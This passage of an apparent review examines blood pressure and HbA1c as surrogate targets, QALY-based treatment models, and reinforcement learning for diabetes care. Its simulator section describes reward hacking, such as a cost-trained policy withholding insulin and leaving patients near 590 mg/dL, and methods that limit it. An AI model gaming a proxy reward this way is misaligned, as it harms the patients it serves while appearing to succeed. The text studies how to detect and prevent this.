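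For the frailest people, the best evidence comes from RETREAT-FRAIL (2025), a trial of withdrawing blood pressure drugs. It enrolled 1,048 frail residents of French nursing homes, all aged 80 or over, who took at least two of these drugs and had an SBP below 130 mmHg. Doctors gradually withdrew drugs from half of them. SBP in this group ended up about 4 mmHg higher than in the usual-care group, and after about three years 61.7% had died, compared with 60.2% under usual care. Withdrawal did not prolong life, though some geriatricians had hoped it would, but it did no detectable harm and left residents with fewer pills to take. A program rewarded for low SBP would not learn to choose withdrawal, because it raises SBP.

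### SBP compared with HbA1c

Lower SBP predicts benefit more reliably than lower HbA1c does. Halpern's 27 trials show 15% fewer major cardiovascular events for each 10 mmHg reduction in SBP. The table compares each trial's actual reduction in events with the reduction expected at that rate, assuming that the rate compounds.

| Trial | Gap in SBP (mmHg) | Expected reduction in events | Actual reduction (95% interval) |
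|---|---|---|---|
| SPRINT | 14.8 | 21% | 25% (11% to 36%) |
| ACCORD | 14.2 | 21% | 12% (−6% to 27%) |
| STEP | 7.8 | 12% | 26% (8% to 40%) |
| ESPRIT | 15.7 | 23% | 12% (1% to 22%) |
| BPROAD | 11.6 | 17% | 21% (10% to 31%) |
| OPTIMAL-DIABETES | 13.6 | 20% | 10% (−6% to 23%) |

The average benefit was 18%, close to the predicted 19%, but some agreement is to be expected because the meta-analysis probably includes most of these trials. The prediction ranks the trials poorly, because STEP had the smallest gap in pressure and the largest benefit, while ESPRIT had the largest gap and only about half the expected benefit. The evidence therefore supports SBP as a guide to whether treatment helps, but gives much less support for using it to estimate the size of the benefit. Baechle and colleagues could not establish even the first of these for HbA1c and deaths.

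The older UK Prospective Diabetes Study also assigned 1,148 of its patients to tighter or looser blood pressure control, and *Pillars of Blood Pressure Management in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports that the tighter target, below 150/85, reduced heart failure and microvascular complications. Systolic blood pressure differed by 10 mmHg between the groups. Based on the association between blood pressure and outcomes among the study's patients, that difference predicted 13% fewer microvascular complications and 15% fewer diabetes-related deaths. The trial found 37% and 32% fewer, with wide confidence intervals. Glucose control in the same study reduced microvascular complications somewhat less than predicted.

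The benefit of lower blood pressure also comes sooner. In SPRINT and BPROAD, the groups' event rates had begun to separate after about a year, so even with a discount factor of 0.9 per quarterly visit, an event prevented at one year would keep about two thirds of its weight. But the benefit doesn't seem to outlast the treatment. In the UK study, it faded once the groups' blood pressures converged, unlike the legacy effect of early glucose control, and in SPRINT the difference in deaths had disappeared some years after the trial ended. A reward should therefore count SBP at every visit, since a low final reading does not make up for years of high ones.

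None of the trials supports rewarding ever lower readings. About 40% of BPROAD's intensive group missed the target after the first year, and the lowest average in any of the trials was 119 mmHg. STEP's lower target went down only to 110 mmHg, and no trial evidence supports a reward for each further mmHg below that.

A reward per mmHg also doesn't account for how much each patient stands to gain. *Blood pressure control decreases risk of heart events* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes an analysis by Bidel and colleagues of 51 trials with 357,440 participants. In that analysis, a 5 mmHg reduction cut major cardiovascular events by about 10% at every level of risk. For someone with a 20% chance of an event in the next five years, that lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, so doctors would have to treat 50 such people to prevent one event. For someone with a 4% chance, they would have to treat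 250. The same fall in SBP would earn the same reward for both patients, who might also feel equally dizzy on the drug.

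## Decision models that count quality-adjusted life years

Since the late 2000s, operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve decisions, have built models of diabetes care that base the reward on quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) instead of HbA1c and blood pressure. These models use the same Markov decision process as reinforcement learning. Each year is weighted from 0 for death to 1 for full health, so two years at 0.5 count as much as one healthy year. The unit comes from health economics, and *Decrements in health‐related quality of life associated with adverse events* notes that NICE requires it in assessments of new treatments.

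### From a blood pressure reading to a QALY

*Markov Decision Processes for Screening and Treatment of Chronic Diseases* (Steimle and Denton, 2021) explains these models, in which a patient's readings are part of the state. In its main diabetes example, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and systolic blood pressure each fall into one of four bands, from low to very high. The state also records which of six drugs the patient takes, giving 4³ × 2⁶ = 4,096 possible states. The probabilities of moving from one band to another came from the records of 663 people with diabetes at the Mayo Clinic.

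A risk equation then turns the state into a probability of a heart attack or stroke over the next year. Many equations predict risk over ten years, so the modeller has to convert it. The hypothetical 72-year-old woman had a ten-year Framingham risk of 24.1% with an SBP of 147 mmHg. If the risk is the same every year, her risk in one year is

1 − (1 − 0.241)^(1/10) ≈ 2.7%

A drug that lowers her blood pressure to 134 mmHg cuts this to about 2.1%, if the modeller leaves out the equation's separate term for treatment. Steimle and Denton warn that assuming a constant rate probably overstates the yearly risk, because risk rises with age.

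The last step is to put a quality cost on events and on treatment. The clearest formula is for cholesterol-lowering statins, in Kurt, Denton and colleagues (2011), in *The structure of optimal statin initiation policies*:

r = τ(1 − mσ)

Here τ is the time between decisions in years, m is 1 if the patient takes a statin and 0 otherwise, and σ is the share of quality lost to side effects. They usually set σ to 0.02, so a year on a statin counts as 0.98 of a year, a loss of about seven days. The reward is zero after a first coronary event or stroke, or after death.

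Suppose the woman's blood pressure drug also takes away 0.02 QALYs a year but lowers her chance of an event this year by 0.6 percentage points. Kurt and colleagues estimate that a 70-year-old woman with diabetes has between 8.0 and 10.1 discounted QALYs left before her first event, depending on her cholesterol. If she has nine, the drug saves about 0.006 × 9 = 0.054 QALYs this year, which is more than she loses by taking it.

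But this answer depends on ending the count at the first event, which keeps the mathematics simple but favours treatment, because it makes a mild heart attack as bad as death. *The effect of patients' risks and preferences on health gains* (Vijan, Sussman and colleagues, 2014) gives life after a heart attack a weight of 0.88. If every event were a heart attack that she survived, she would lose 0.12 × 9, or about 1.1 QALYs, each time. The drug would then save less than 0.007 QALYs a year and wouldn't be worth taking. The true value lies somewhere in between, because some heart attacks kill and survivors tend to die younger.

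These models usually discount by 0.97 a year, so a benefit twenty years away keeps 54% of its value.

### When to start a drug

In 2009 Brian Denton, Murat Kurt and colleagues used this approach to work out when people with type 2 diabetes should start a statin. INFORMS (2009), the professional society for operations research, describes their model as weighing the medical advantages of statins against the financial cost. The answer depended on the risk equation. For white women, the earliest age it made sense to start was 50 with the UKPDS equation, 46 with Framingham's, and 40, the youngest age the team considered, with a third model, Archimedes. With the UKPDS equation every white man should start eventually, but with the other two some men at low risk never should.

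To weigh money against health, a modeller has to choose a dollar value for a QALY. Steimle and Denton report that $50,000 and $100,000 are common choices, but the right figure is disputed. At $50,000, a drug that costs $1,000 a year has to add 0.02 QALYs a year to be worth prescribing. Kurt and colleagues subtract the same amount for a statin's side effects, so a drug's cost can rule it out just as side effects can. A patient whose insurer pays for the drug might reasonably want it anyway.

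Kurt and colleagues modeled the decision from the patient's perspective and ignored the price of treatment. In their main analysis, a man diagnosed at 40 should start a statin at once if his total cholesterol is at least 5.5 times his HDL cholesterol, while a woman of 40 should wait whatever her ratio. The threshold falls as patients age, because their risk rises. Waiting gains the woman little, at most 0.11 QALYs, or 40 days, compared with starting at diagnosis. But if σ, the quality of life lost per year on a statin, is 0.03 instead of 0.02, a difference of less than four days a year, waiting gains her up to 0.25 QALYs.

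In *Optimizing the simultaneous management of blood pressure and cholesterol*, Mason, Denton and colleagues (2014) extended the method to several drugs at once and traced the trade-off between QALYs and cost. Separate committees wrote the American guidelines for blood pressure and cholesterol, although both conditions affect the risk of heart attack and stroke. Steimle and Denton reran the model with newer data and a simpler reward, which counts the years before the first heart attack or stroke and subtracts the cost of the drugs. With each of the three risk equations they used, the model's best policy delayed the first event longer than the guidelines did for the same spending.

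*Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning* cites several simulation studies in which treatment plans derived from these models outperformed guidelines. When researchers find the best policy for a simulated patient and then test it on that same patient, a guideline can at best tie with it. The comparison shows how much worse the guideline performs if the model is accurate, but it is not evidence that the model is accurate.

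Both the statin model and the combined one treat starting a drug as permanent, so neither can help a clinician decide when to stop one. *Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension* similarly restricts a learned policy to plans that never become less intensive as a patient gets older or sicker. Clinicians may find such plans easier to follow, but the restriction excludes the gradual withdrawal that RETREAT-FRAIL tested in nursing homes with no detectable harm to residents.

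### One point of HbA1c at 45 and at 75

Vijan and colleagues used QALYs to evaluate glucose lowering by simulating American adults with type 2 diabetes whose HbA1c was lowered by one percentage point for life. They estimated the reduction in early damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves from trial results, mainly from the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, and assumed 15% fewer coronary events. Each complication lowered the patient's quality-of-life weight, to 0.69 for loss of sight, 0.64 for a stroke, 0.61 for kidney failure and 0.60 for an amputation.

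They also subtracted between 0.001 and 0.05 quality-adjusted life years for each year of treatment. The lower figure was their estimate of the burden of taking a daily pill, and the higher one equals about 18 days of healthy life lost each year. The table shows the lifetime effect of lowering HbA1c from 8.5% to 7.5%, converted from their figures into days of full health. The first row extends their figures to a treatment with no burden.

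| Burden of treatment (days lost a year) | Diagnosed at 45 | Diagnosed at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +342 | +42 |
| 0.001 (0.4 days) | +331 | +38 |
| 0.01 (3.7 days) | +225 | 0 |
| 0.025 (9 days) | +50 | −62 |
| 0.05 (18 days) | −238 | −164 |

If treatment imposed no burden, the 45-year-old would gain about eight times as much as the 75-year-old from the same fall in HbA1c, because complications take decades to develop. The burden starts immediately, and it cancels the whole benefit at about 11 days a year for the younger patient and at less than 4 for the older one. A reward based on the fall in HbA1c would be identical in all ten cases.

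Real treatments fall on both sides of these limits. Vijan and colleagues put metformin's average burden at 0.004 and found that starting it at diagnosis added 1.2 QALYs at age 45 and 0.15 at age 75. They put insulin's burden at 0.037, mostly from the daily injections. Switching to insulin ten years after diagnosis lowered patients' HbA1c by a full point but reduced their QALYs at every age, and those diagnosed at 45 lost about half a year of healthy life.

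The assumptions mostly favoured treatment. Vijan and colleagues did not discount later benefits, although doing so would have shrunk the younger patient's gain most, and they left out the extra deaths in ACCORD. When they added those deaths to the simulation of lowering HbA1c from 7.5% to 6.5%, treatment harmed patients of every age. But they counted only the benefits that come from lowering HbA1c, which would exclude empagliflozin's much larger effect on survival.

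In other models, much of a drug's value can come from effects other than lowering HbA1c. *Cost–utility analysis of liraglutide compared with sulphonylurea or sitagliptin* estimated that HbA1c accounted for only 11% of the QALYs that the GLP-1 drug liraglutide gained over the sulfonylurea glimepiride, and that lower blood pressure, weight and blood fats accounted for the rest. HbA1c accounted for 54% of the QALYs gained over sitagliptin, a DPP-4 inhibitor.

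QALYs also provide a way to weigh one measure against another, which a reward built from several biomarkers needs. In a model of type 1 diabetes, *The Health Economic Value of Changes in Glycaemic Control* valued a one-point fall in HbA1c at 0.61 QALYs. A weight gain of 3 kg together with 30% more hypoglycaemia reduced QALYs by 0.23, more than a third of that benefit.

Models can differ on which measure matters most. Vijan and colleagues write that the benefits of blood pressure drugs and statins "dwarf" those of glucose control. *The healthcare and economic burden associated with inadequate risk factor control*, which modelled patients in Hong Kong over five and ten years, found that controlling HbA1c gained more QALYs than controlling any other single risk factor. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Vijan's comparison used the patients with most to gain from a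 statin. Still, a designer who took reward weights from one model would get a different policy than a designer who used the other.

### What the risk equations assume

A model that predicts a treatment's benefit from HbA1c and SBP still assumes that they are good surrogates, even if neither is in the reward. When it lowers a patient's SBP and looks up her new risk, it assumes that the drug gives her the risk of someone whose pressure was lower to begin with. ALLHAT showed that this assumption fails for doxazosin. A model that represented doxazosin and chlorthalidone only by their effect on SBP would rate them almost equal, even with a perfect measure of welfare as its reward. Modellers can avoid this by using each drug's measured effect on strokes and deaths, where a large enough trial exists.

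The risk equations also become outdated. The Framingham study began in 1948, and Steimle and Denton note that the risk of heart disease and stroke has since fallen considerably. An equation that predicts twice the true risk doubles the apparent benefit of a drug but leaves its burden unchanged, which is enough to reverse the recommendation for patients near the break-even point.

Checks against real patients are weak. Mason and colleagues' model predicted 18.9 years before the first event after age 50 for people with diabetes who took no drugs, and 21.2 years under the American guidelines. The actual figure for Framingham participants with diabetes was 14.2 years. Steimle and Denton offer reasonable explanations, including the fall in risk since the study began. Still, the 4.7-year difference between the no-drug prediction and the Framingham figure is about twice the predicted gain from treatment,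 2.3 years. The best test would be to predict the outcomes of current patients and wait to see what happens, but they say researchers almost never do this for chronic disease because it takes too long.

### Whose quality of life

Many quality weights come from time trade-off interviews. The interviewer describes a life with, for example, daily injections, and asks how much of it the person would give up to be rid of them. Someone who considers ten years with injections equal to 9.7 years without gives them a burden of 0.03. Ridderstråle, Evans and colleagues used this method in *Estimating the impact of changes in HbA1c* (2016) to value changes in HbA1c, weight and injection routine. Some of them worked for Novo Nordisk, which sells insulin and has a stake in the answers because a difference of 0.01 can decide whether a drug looks worthwhile.

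An average weight can be wrong for nearly everyone. Vijan and colleagues' 0.004 for metformin comes almost entirely from the 10% of patients with persistent stomach trouble, who lose 0.04 a year, while the other 90% lose next to nothing. By the table's figures, a 75-year-old with persistent stomach trouble who stayed on the drug would lose about a quarter of a QALY instead of gaining 0.15, but a program that uses the average would keep her on it. Estimates for insulin range from 0.02 to 0.12, which covers both clear benefit and clear harm for a 45-year-old.

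Patients' priorities also differ from the usual rewards. In *Differences in Importance Attached to Drug Effects*, researchers asked Dutch and Turkish patients to choose between hypothetical drugs. Cardiovascular risk mattered most, followed by hypoglycaemia, stomach side effects and weight, with HbA1c fifth of six. The wording of such questions may affect the answers, because few people know what a point of HbA1c is worth to them. To test this, *Be Careful What You Ask For* randomly assigned 3,160 insulin users to surveys that described the benefit of treatment either as lower HbA1c or as a lower risk of long-term complications.

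The best-known ethical objection to QALYs is that extra years of life count for less when a person has a disability. With a weight of 0.69 for loss of sight, ten extra years count as 6.9 QALYs for a blind person and 10 for a sighted person in full health. A program that used QALYs to share out scarce nurse visits would tend to favour the sighted person. The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy" in 1987, because the disability leads to a second disadvantage. The US Affordable Care Act bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers, and the law's wording refers to measures that discount a life because of disability. Defenders of the QALY reply that the same low weight makes preventing blindness valuable, and that any way of sharing out care has to compare patients. People also disagree about whose weights to use, since those who live with a disability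 often rate their lives higher than the general public does.

Most of these problems matter less when a program only chooses among treatments for one patient, because it doesn't compare her with other patients. But it still assumes that she would trade length of life for quality at a constant rate. Someone might put up with almost any treatment to see a grandchild finish school, but very little treatment after that.

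### QALYs and preferences in learned rewards

Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a hypertension treatment policy using discounted QALYs, minus a deduction for the burden of medication, as the reward. Their method groups patients with similar cardiovascular risk and pushes each patient's treatment towards that of the group member with the best expected result. It produced more QALYs and more even results than earlier learning methods. But people with similar risk may feel very differently about taking tablets, so a plan that suits the best-scoring patient could be a bad one for someone who hates taking them.

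In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of a bowel disease, always intensifying herbal treatment had the highest estimated reward (0.864) when the learned reward left out the burden of treatment. The policy that took this burden into account scored 0.552. Among the patients with the least inflammation, it recommended a reduced dose for 28% but still intensified treatment for nearly half.

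A short time horizon can also leave out benefits. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Markov Decision Process–Based Personalized Follow-Up Planning for Type 2 Diabetes*, used records from 41,398 patients to plan how often and by what means clinics should follow them up, and projected cost-effectiveness over 12 months. Very little of the benefit in Vijan and colleagues' table would occur within that time.

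A more direct way to include preferences is to ask each patient. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses questionnaire answers at each stage of treatment to set the reward:

reward = wF + (1 − w)S

F is a score for how well the treatment works, S is a score for toxicity, and w is the weight on F, between 0 and 1, which the program infers from the patient's answers. A patient with a weight of 0.8 cares four times as much about F as about S. The weight can change between stages, for example after a patient has had a year of bad side effects. But if F is the fall in HbA1c, her answers only determine how much that proxy counts. She might give it a high weight because she believes that lowering HbA1c protects her heart.

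Programs can also infer a reward from behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning, or from people's judgements about which of two courses of treatment went better. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) applies learning from human feedback to glucose. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) says such judgements are expensive to collect on a large scale, and looks for them in clinical notes instead. Behaviour is easier to observe, but in diabetes the recorded behaviour is mostly what doctors did. Vijan and colleagues point out that doctors and health plans are often judged on whether patients' HbA1c is below 7%. A program that inferred its reward from those doctors' prescriptions could easily end up treating an HbA1c below 7% as the goal of treatment.

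## Experiments on simulated patients

Researchers can use computer models of patients to see what happens when a program maximises a bad reward, a test they could not run on real patients. They also choose the true objective, so they can measure how far the program departs from it. A policy learned from medical records is harder to check because the records don't show how the same patients would have done on other treatment. The best-known experiments on reward hacking in diabetes all simulate people with type 1 diabetes, in which the pancreas makes almost no insulin.

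### The simulator

Engineers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the model, and in 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal experiments in testing programs that control insulin pumps. SimGlucose is a free version with 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Each patient is a set of equations with its own constants. The central equation tracks glucose in the blood:

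change per minute = output of the liver + glucose arriving from the gut − use by the brain and other organs that need no insulin − loss in urine − net flow into muscle and other tissues

Insulin lowers the liver's glucose output and increases glucose uptake by the tissues. Insulin injected under the skin takes hours to act fully, so a program that waits until glucose is high and then gives a large dose may cause low glucose later.

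In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), the learner receives the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses every five minutes, then sets the next insulin dose. The readings come from a simulated sensor and contain errors. The learner gets no data on meals, so it has to infer them from rising glucose.

The simulator has no patient like the hypothetical 72-year-old woman. It does not model tablets, blood pressure, sight loss or stroke.

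### Scoring a glucose reading

To judge a policy, researchers turn each glucose reading into a risk score. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, list the score as "magni_bg", apparently after Lalo Magni, an engineer who published such an index with colleagues in 2007. For a glucose of x mg/dL,

risk = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln x)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

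The score is zero at a glucose level of about 139 mg/dL (7.7 mmol/L) and rises on both sides. Readings of 70 and 280 both score 25. The score rises faster on the low side because low glucose can kill within hours. A drop from 70 to 50 adds 31 points, while a rise from 280 to 300 adds about 5.

Magni's index adapts an older one by Boris Kovatchev and colleagues, which Pan and colleagues cite:

risk = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln x)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

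The two indices disagree about ordinary readings.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Magni | Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| 70 | 25.0 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 180 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| 280 | 25.0 | 29.3 |

Kovatchev's index rates a glucose reading of 70 mg/dL about as bad as 180. Magni's rates 70 as bad as 280, and rates a normal reading of 100 worse than 180. Like Desman and colleagues' reward, Magni's index favours keeping glucose well above low levels, which suits a program that doses insulin. But the experiments treat such an index as the patient's true interest, and a policy that is best on one index may not be best on the other.

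### Larger networks and a bigger bill

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings, including road traffic and Covid restrictions. In the glucose setting they tested one proxy, the risk index. Their "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit for low glucose. They had in mind a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment. In a survey at a Connecticut diabetes centre, published in 2019, about one in four people said they had used less insulin than prescribed because of its cost.

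The researchers varied the learner's capability by changing the size of its neural networks, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the setting. In settings other than the glucose experiment, they also varied training time, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations. In the glucose experiment, larger networks achieved a better risk score but a higher cost, because they gave more insulin and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, which is more than three months' supply for someone who takes 40 units a day.

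Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on who pays for the insulin and how much it costs. The larger networks treated the patient better if glucose is the only measure, and manufacturers cut the American list prices of several insulins by 70% or more in 2023 and 2024. Still, the experiment shows that a better optimiser can leave a patient worse off by a measure that the reward omits. The decline was gradual, whereas in some of the traffic and Covid experiments a somewhat larger network suddenly switched to a different strategy.

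In most of the settings tested, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for policies that exploited the proxy. So a designer cannot rule out reward hacking by checking that a reward usually agrees with the true goal.

### Why a correlation breaks

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as current practice. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

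For glucose, they swapped the roles that Pan and colleagues had assigned, making financial cost the proxy and the risk index the true reward. An invented example shows how low cost can accompany low risk under one policy and high risk under another.

| Situation | Share of time under the reference policy | Cost per day | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low glucose | 10% | $30 | 30 |
| Moderate glucose | 89% | $10 | 5 |
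| Very high glucose, insulin stopped | 1% | $0 | 100 |

Low blood sugar is expensive because some episodes end in an emergency visit, so under the reference policy cheap days are mostly safe days. The correlation between saving money and avoiding risk is 0.47. It would be 1 without the state in the table's third row, and it stays positive even with that state included because the reference policy rarely puts the patient in it. A program that minimises cost alone will stop the insulin and keep the patient in that state all the time, which cuts cost from $11.90 a day to zero and raises average risk from 8.45 to 100.

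The definition also applies outside simulators. HbA1c correlates with survival among people who receive ordinary care, and ACCORD's intensive protocol pushed HbA1c far below its usual level. If the extra deaths under the protocol were not due to chance, the protocol was reward hacking by this definition, with ordinary care as the reference policy and survival as the true reward.

### Penalising departures from the reference policy

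Since the correlation holds only where the reference policy goes, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the program for going elsewhere. It maximises

J(proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

J(proxy) is the average discounted proxy reward, and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time across situations. It is the ratio of the new policy's share of time in each situation to the reference policy's share, averaged over the new policy's time, minus 1.

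In the example, λ is about 5.4. Stopping insulin altogether makes χ² equal to 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, so the penalty is about 54, far more than the $11.90 saved. A policy that replaces every low with moderate glucose saves only $2 a day, but its χ² is 0.11 and its penalty is 1.8, so the savings still exceed the penalty. This policy also lowers the average risk from 8.45 to 5.95.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that whenever the proxy gain exceeds the penalty, the true reward must also have improved on the reference policy. But if the reference policy never enters a situation, the ratio is infinite and the new policy must avoid that situation too, even if the unfamiliar treatment would be better.

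A common alternative, used in training chatbots, penalises a program when its individual actions differ from those of a reference policy. This works badly for glucose control, because the program can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy every five minutes. Each dose looks almost normal, but over many hours glucose drifts far out of range.

In the experiment, the reference policy imitated a standard controller, which sets the dose based on how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Training ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 decisions each, or about 475 years of treatment in total. The table gives the median risk over five repetitions, using the best setting for each kind of penalty. The averages assume that each run lasted its full 5,760 readings, or 20 days, and that there was no extra deduction for deaths.

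| Policy | Total risk (thousands) | Average per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 72.6 | 12.6 |
| Trained on cost alone | 599.0 | 104 |
| Trained on cost, penalty on different actions | 73.4 | 12.7 |
| Trained on cost, penalty on different situations and actions | 47.6 | 8.3 |
| Trained on the risk index itself | 43.4 | 7.5 |

An average score of 104 corresponds to a constant glucose of about 590 mg/dL (33 mmol/L). A real person with type 1 diabetes at that level would probably be in hospital with ketoacidosis. If the proxy reward counts only the cost of insulin and of visits caused by low glucose, as in Pan and colleagues' calculation, withholding insulin reduces both costs and carries no penalty.

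With the penalty on situations, the program achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the risk index itself, without access to that index during training. The result depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. With λ at 0.01, the total risk was 47.5 thousand. It was 164 thousand at 0.0005 and 113 thousand at 0.05, both worse than the reference policy. The formula would give 0.01 only if r were about 0.98. The researchers found the best value by checking the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't do.

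### Correcting the reward by comparison

A designer can also try to repair the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward and learn a correction to add to it. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run it alongside a reference policy.
3. Ask a judge which of two stretches of treatment went better.
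4. Adjust the correction so that the reward agrees with the judge.

Many corrections to the proxy reward could explain the same answers from the judge. If the judge prefers stretch A but the proxy scores B higher, the program could raise the reward for A or lower it for B. The method favours lowering it for B, on the assumption that faulty rewards are usually too high for bad behaviour. Where the judge and the proxy already agree, the method discourages any change. Without these two rules, the program learned to overvalue whatever the reference policy did.

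On the glucose task, the method did better than the alternatives that learned a reward from scratch or corrected the proxy in other ways. It did so even though the cost proxy breaks the assumption: it penalizes good treatment too heavily, because good treatment uses more insulin. But when the researchers trained a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair, the policy's performance eventually got worse, so the reward still had faults that a more thorough search could find.

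The feedback came from a program rather than from people. The program favoured the stretch with the better risk score, with occasional errors when the scores were close. Each round required 1,521 comparisons, from 39 samples of each policy, and most of the stretches lasted almost a week. A diabetes specialist who spent one minute on each comparison would need about 25 hours a round.

With human judges, the method could in principle account for things that glucose readings don't capture, such as a patient's preference for fewer night-time alarms. But a specialist who sees only two glucose traces has to judge by glucose, and a patient can't live the same week twice to compare two policies.

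### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu and colleagues leave the proxy alone and assume that the true reward could be any function with correlation r to it under the reference policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible on the least favourable of these. The mathematics gives that worst case directly, so the program doesn't have to search for it. With both rewards rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the program maximises

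r × J(proxy) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − J(proxy)²)

This objective resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' but has a smaller quantity under the square root, and it can give a stronger guarantee. In the invented example, the policy that replaces lows with moderate glucose lowers average risk by 2.5 points. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees a reduction of at least 0.8 points, and this one guarantees at least 1.1.

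Across their experiments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method and competitive results on the true reward. To avoid tuning on the true reward, they tried values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one whose policy had the best worst-case result, which was 0.9 for glucose. That choice is a little circular, because a higher r assumes a better proxy and so excludes the rewards under which the policy would do worst. Training on the glucose task took about 37 hours instead of 7, mostly because they estimated χ² more carefully.

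They also have a version for designers who know which features matter but not how to weight them. It could suit diabetes well, where doctors agree that hypoglycaemia, high glucose and treatment burden all matter but disagree about how much each matters relative to the others. They left it out of the glucose experiment because the proxy and the true reward each had only one feature, and choosing a sensible combination would have required clinical knowledge.

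### A limit on low glucose

Thomas and colleagues, whose standard algorithm often increased hypoglycaemia despite a penalty for it, proposed taking that harm out of the trade-off. Their program adjusts the rule that a patient uses to calculate a mealtime insulin dose from the carbohydrate in the meal and the current glucose. The reward still scores glucose, but a new rule must also pass a separate test:

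Pr(low glucose under the new rule ≤ low glucose under the current rule) ≥ 0.95

The probability refers to the data the algorithm happens to receive. The algorithm divides its data in two, using one part to find a promising rule and the other to test it. If the test can't establish with enough confidence that lows will not increase, the algorithm returns no solution and the patient keeps the current rule. In simulation, this kept harmful changes within the 5% limit, but the algorithm recommended nothing when data were scarce.

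In Sun and colleagues' reward, by contrast, a large enough chance of getting HbA1c below 7% can outweigh an episode of hypoglycaemia. Under the constraint, no improvement in average glucose can make up for more lows. That protects a frail patient, but it could also deny a healthy 30-year-old a large improvement that came with a few more mild episodes. The designer can relax the limit, but then has to decide how many episodes are acceptable. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints in general move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

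A constraint also covers only the harm it is written to limit. The policy that left its patient near 590 mg/dL could easily pass a test for low glucose, since withholding insulin reliably avoids lows. Thomas and colleagues' reward guards against this by also penalizing high glucose, but a cost reward with the same constraint would not.

### Glucose as the true reward

The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues and the two later groups show that an optimiser will exploit a bad proxy, and that several methods can limit the damage. But the bad proxy was money, and the "true" reward was computed from glucose. All three groups assumed that a reward built from glucose serves patients, so their experiments can't test whether it does. A program trained directly on the risk index counts as ideal, whatever it does to the patient's weight, sleep or fear of hypoglycaemia. Pan and colleagues did use a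 glucose score as the proxy, but they judged it by cost.

Suppose one patient's glucose stays at 150 mg/dL, while another spends half the time at 50 and half at 250. HbA1c would not distinguish them, but Magni's index gives them 0.3 and 37. Researchers could use the simulator to train a program to lower average glucose, then score it on the index to see how often its patients end up like the second. None of the four papers that use the cost and risk scores reports this experiment. Simulations that measure time to control, or how soon readings reach their targets, also judge treatment by biomarkers.

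Such a test would still compare one glucose score with another over a few weeks. The three later papers also discount by 0.99 for every five-minute decision, so a reading one day ahead gets only about 6% of its full weight, and late complications would get almost none. To test a glucose reward against patient welfare, a simulator would need to include complications, side effects and deaths, and how each treatment changes them. The decision models that count QALYs attempt this, but they take those effects from trials and risk equations, so a simulator built the same way could reveal only harms that had already been measured.

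## Treatment policies learned from medical records

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a treatment policy from medical records without trying it on patients. Unlike simulators, the records describe real patients, some of whom had strokes or died, so in principle a program could learn from them about harms nobody anticipated. But a record includes only the outcome of the treatment the doctor chose, so the program's designers have to estimate how patients would have done if doctors had followed the learned policy. This is called off-policy evaluation.

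### Three systems

Zheng et al. and Sun et al. trained their systems on records of people with type 2 diabetes. *Precision Medicine for Hypertension Patients with Type 2 Diabetes via Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Lee and Park, 2022) used records of people who had both hypertension and type 2 diabetes. All three groups concluded that their systems could improve on doctors' choices, although no patient received a system's recommendation.

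| | Zheng and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16,665 in New York, 2009–2017 | 189,520 in Singapore, 2013–2018 | 14,934 in South Korea, 2003–2013 |
| State | Personal details, plus test results and prescriptions from the past six months | 49 numbers covering tests, medical history, risks and current drugs | One of 108 combinations of complications, age, duration of disease, blood pressure and body mass index |
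| Actions | 9 groups of glucose drugs, 10 of blood pressure drugs, 5 of cholesterol drugs, and combinations | 13 changes to glucose treatment, 16 blood pressure regimens, 8 cholesterol regimens | 14 blood pressure regimens of one to three drugs |
| Agreement with doctors | Glucose 86%, blood pressure 83%, heart risk 98%, all three together 71% | Glucose 43%, blood pressure 51%, cholesterol 59% | Same as the commonest prescription in 85% of states for men, 81% for women |

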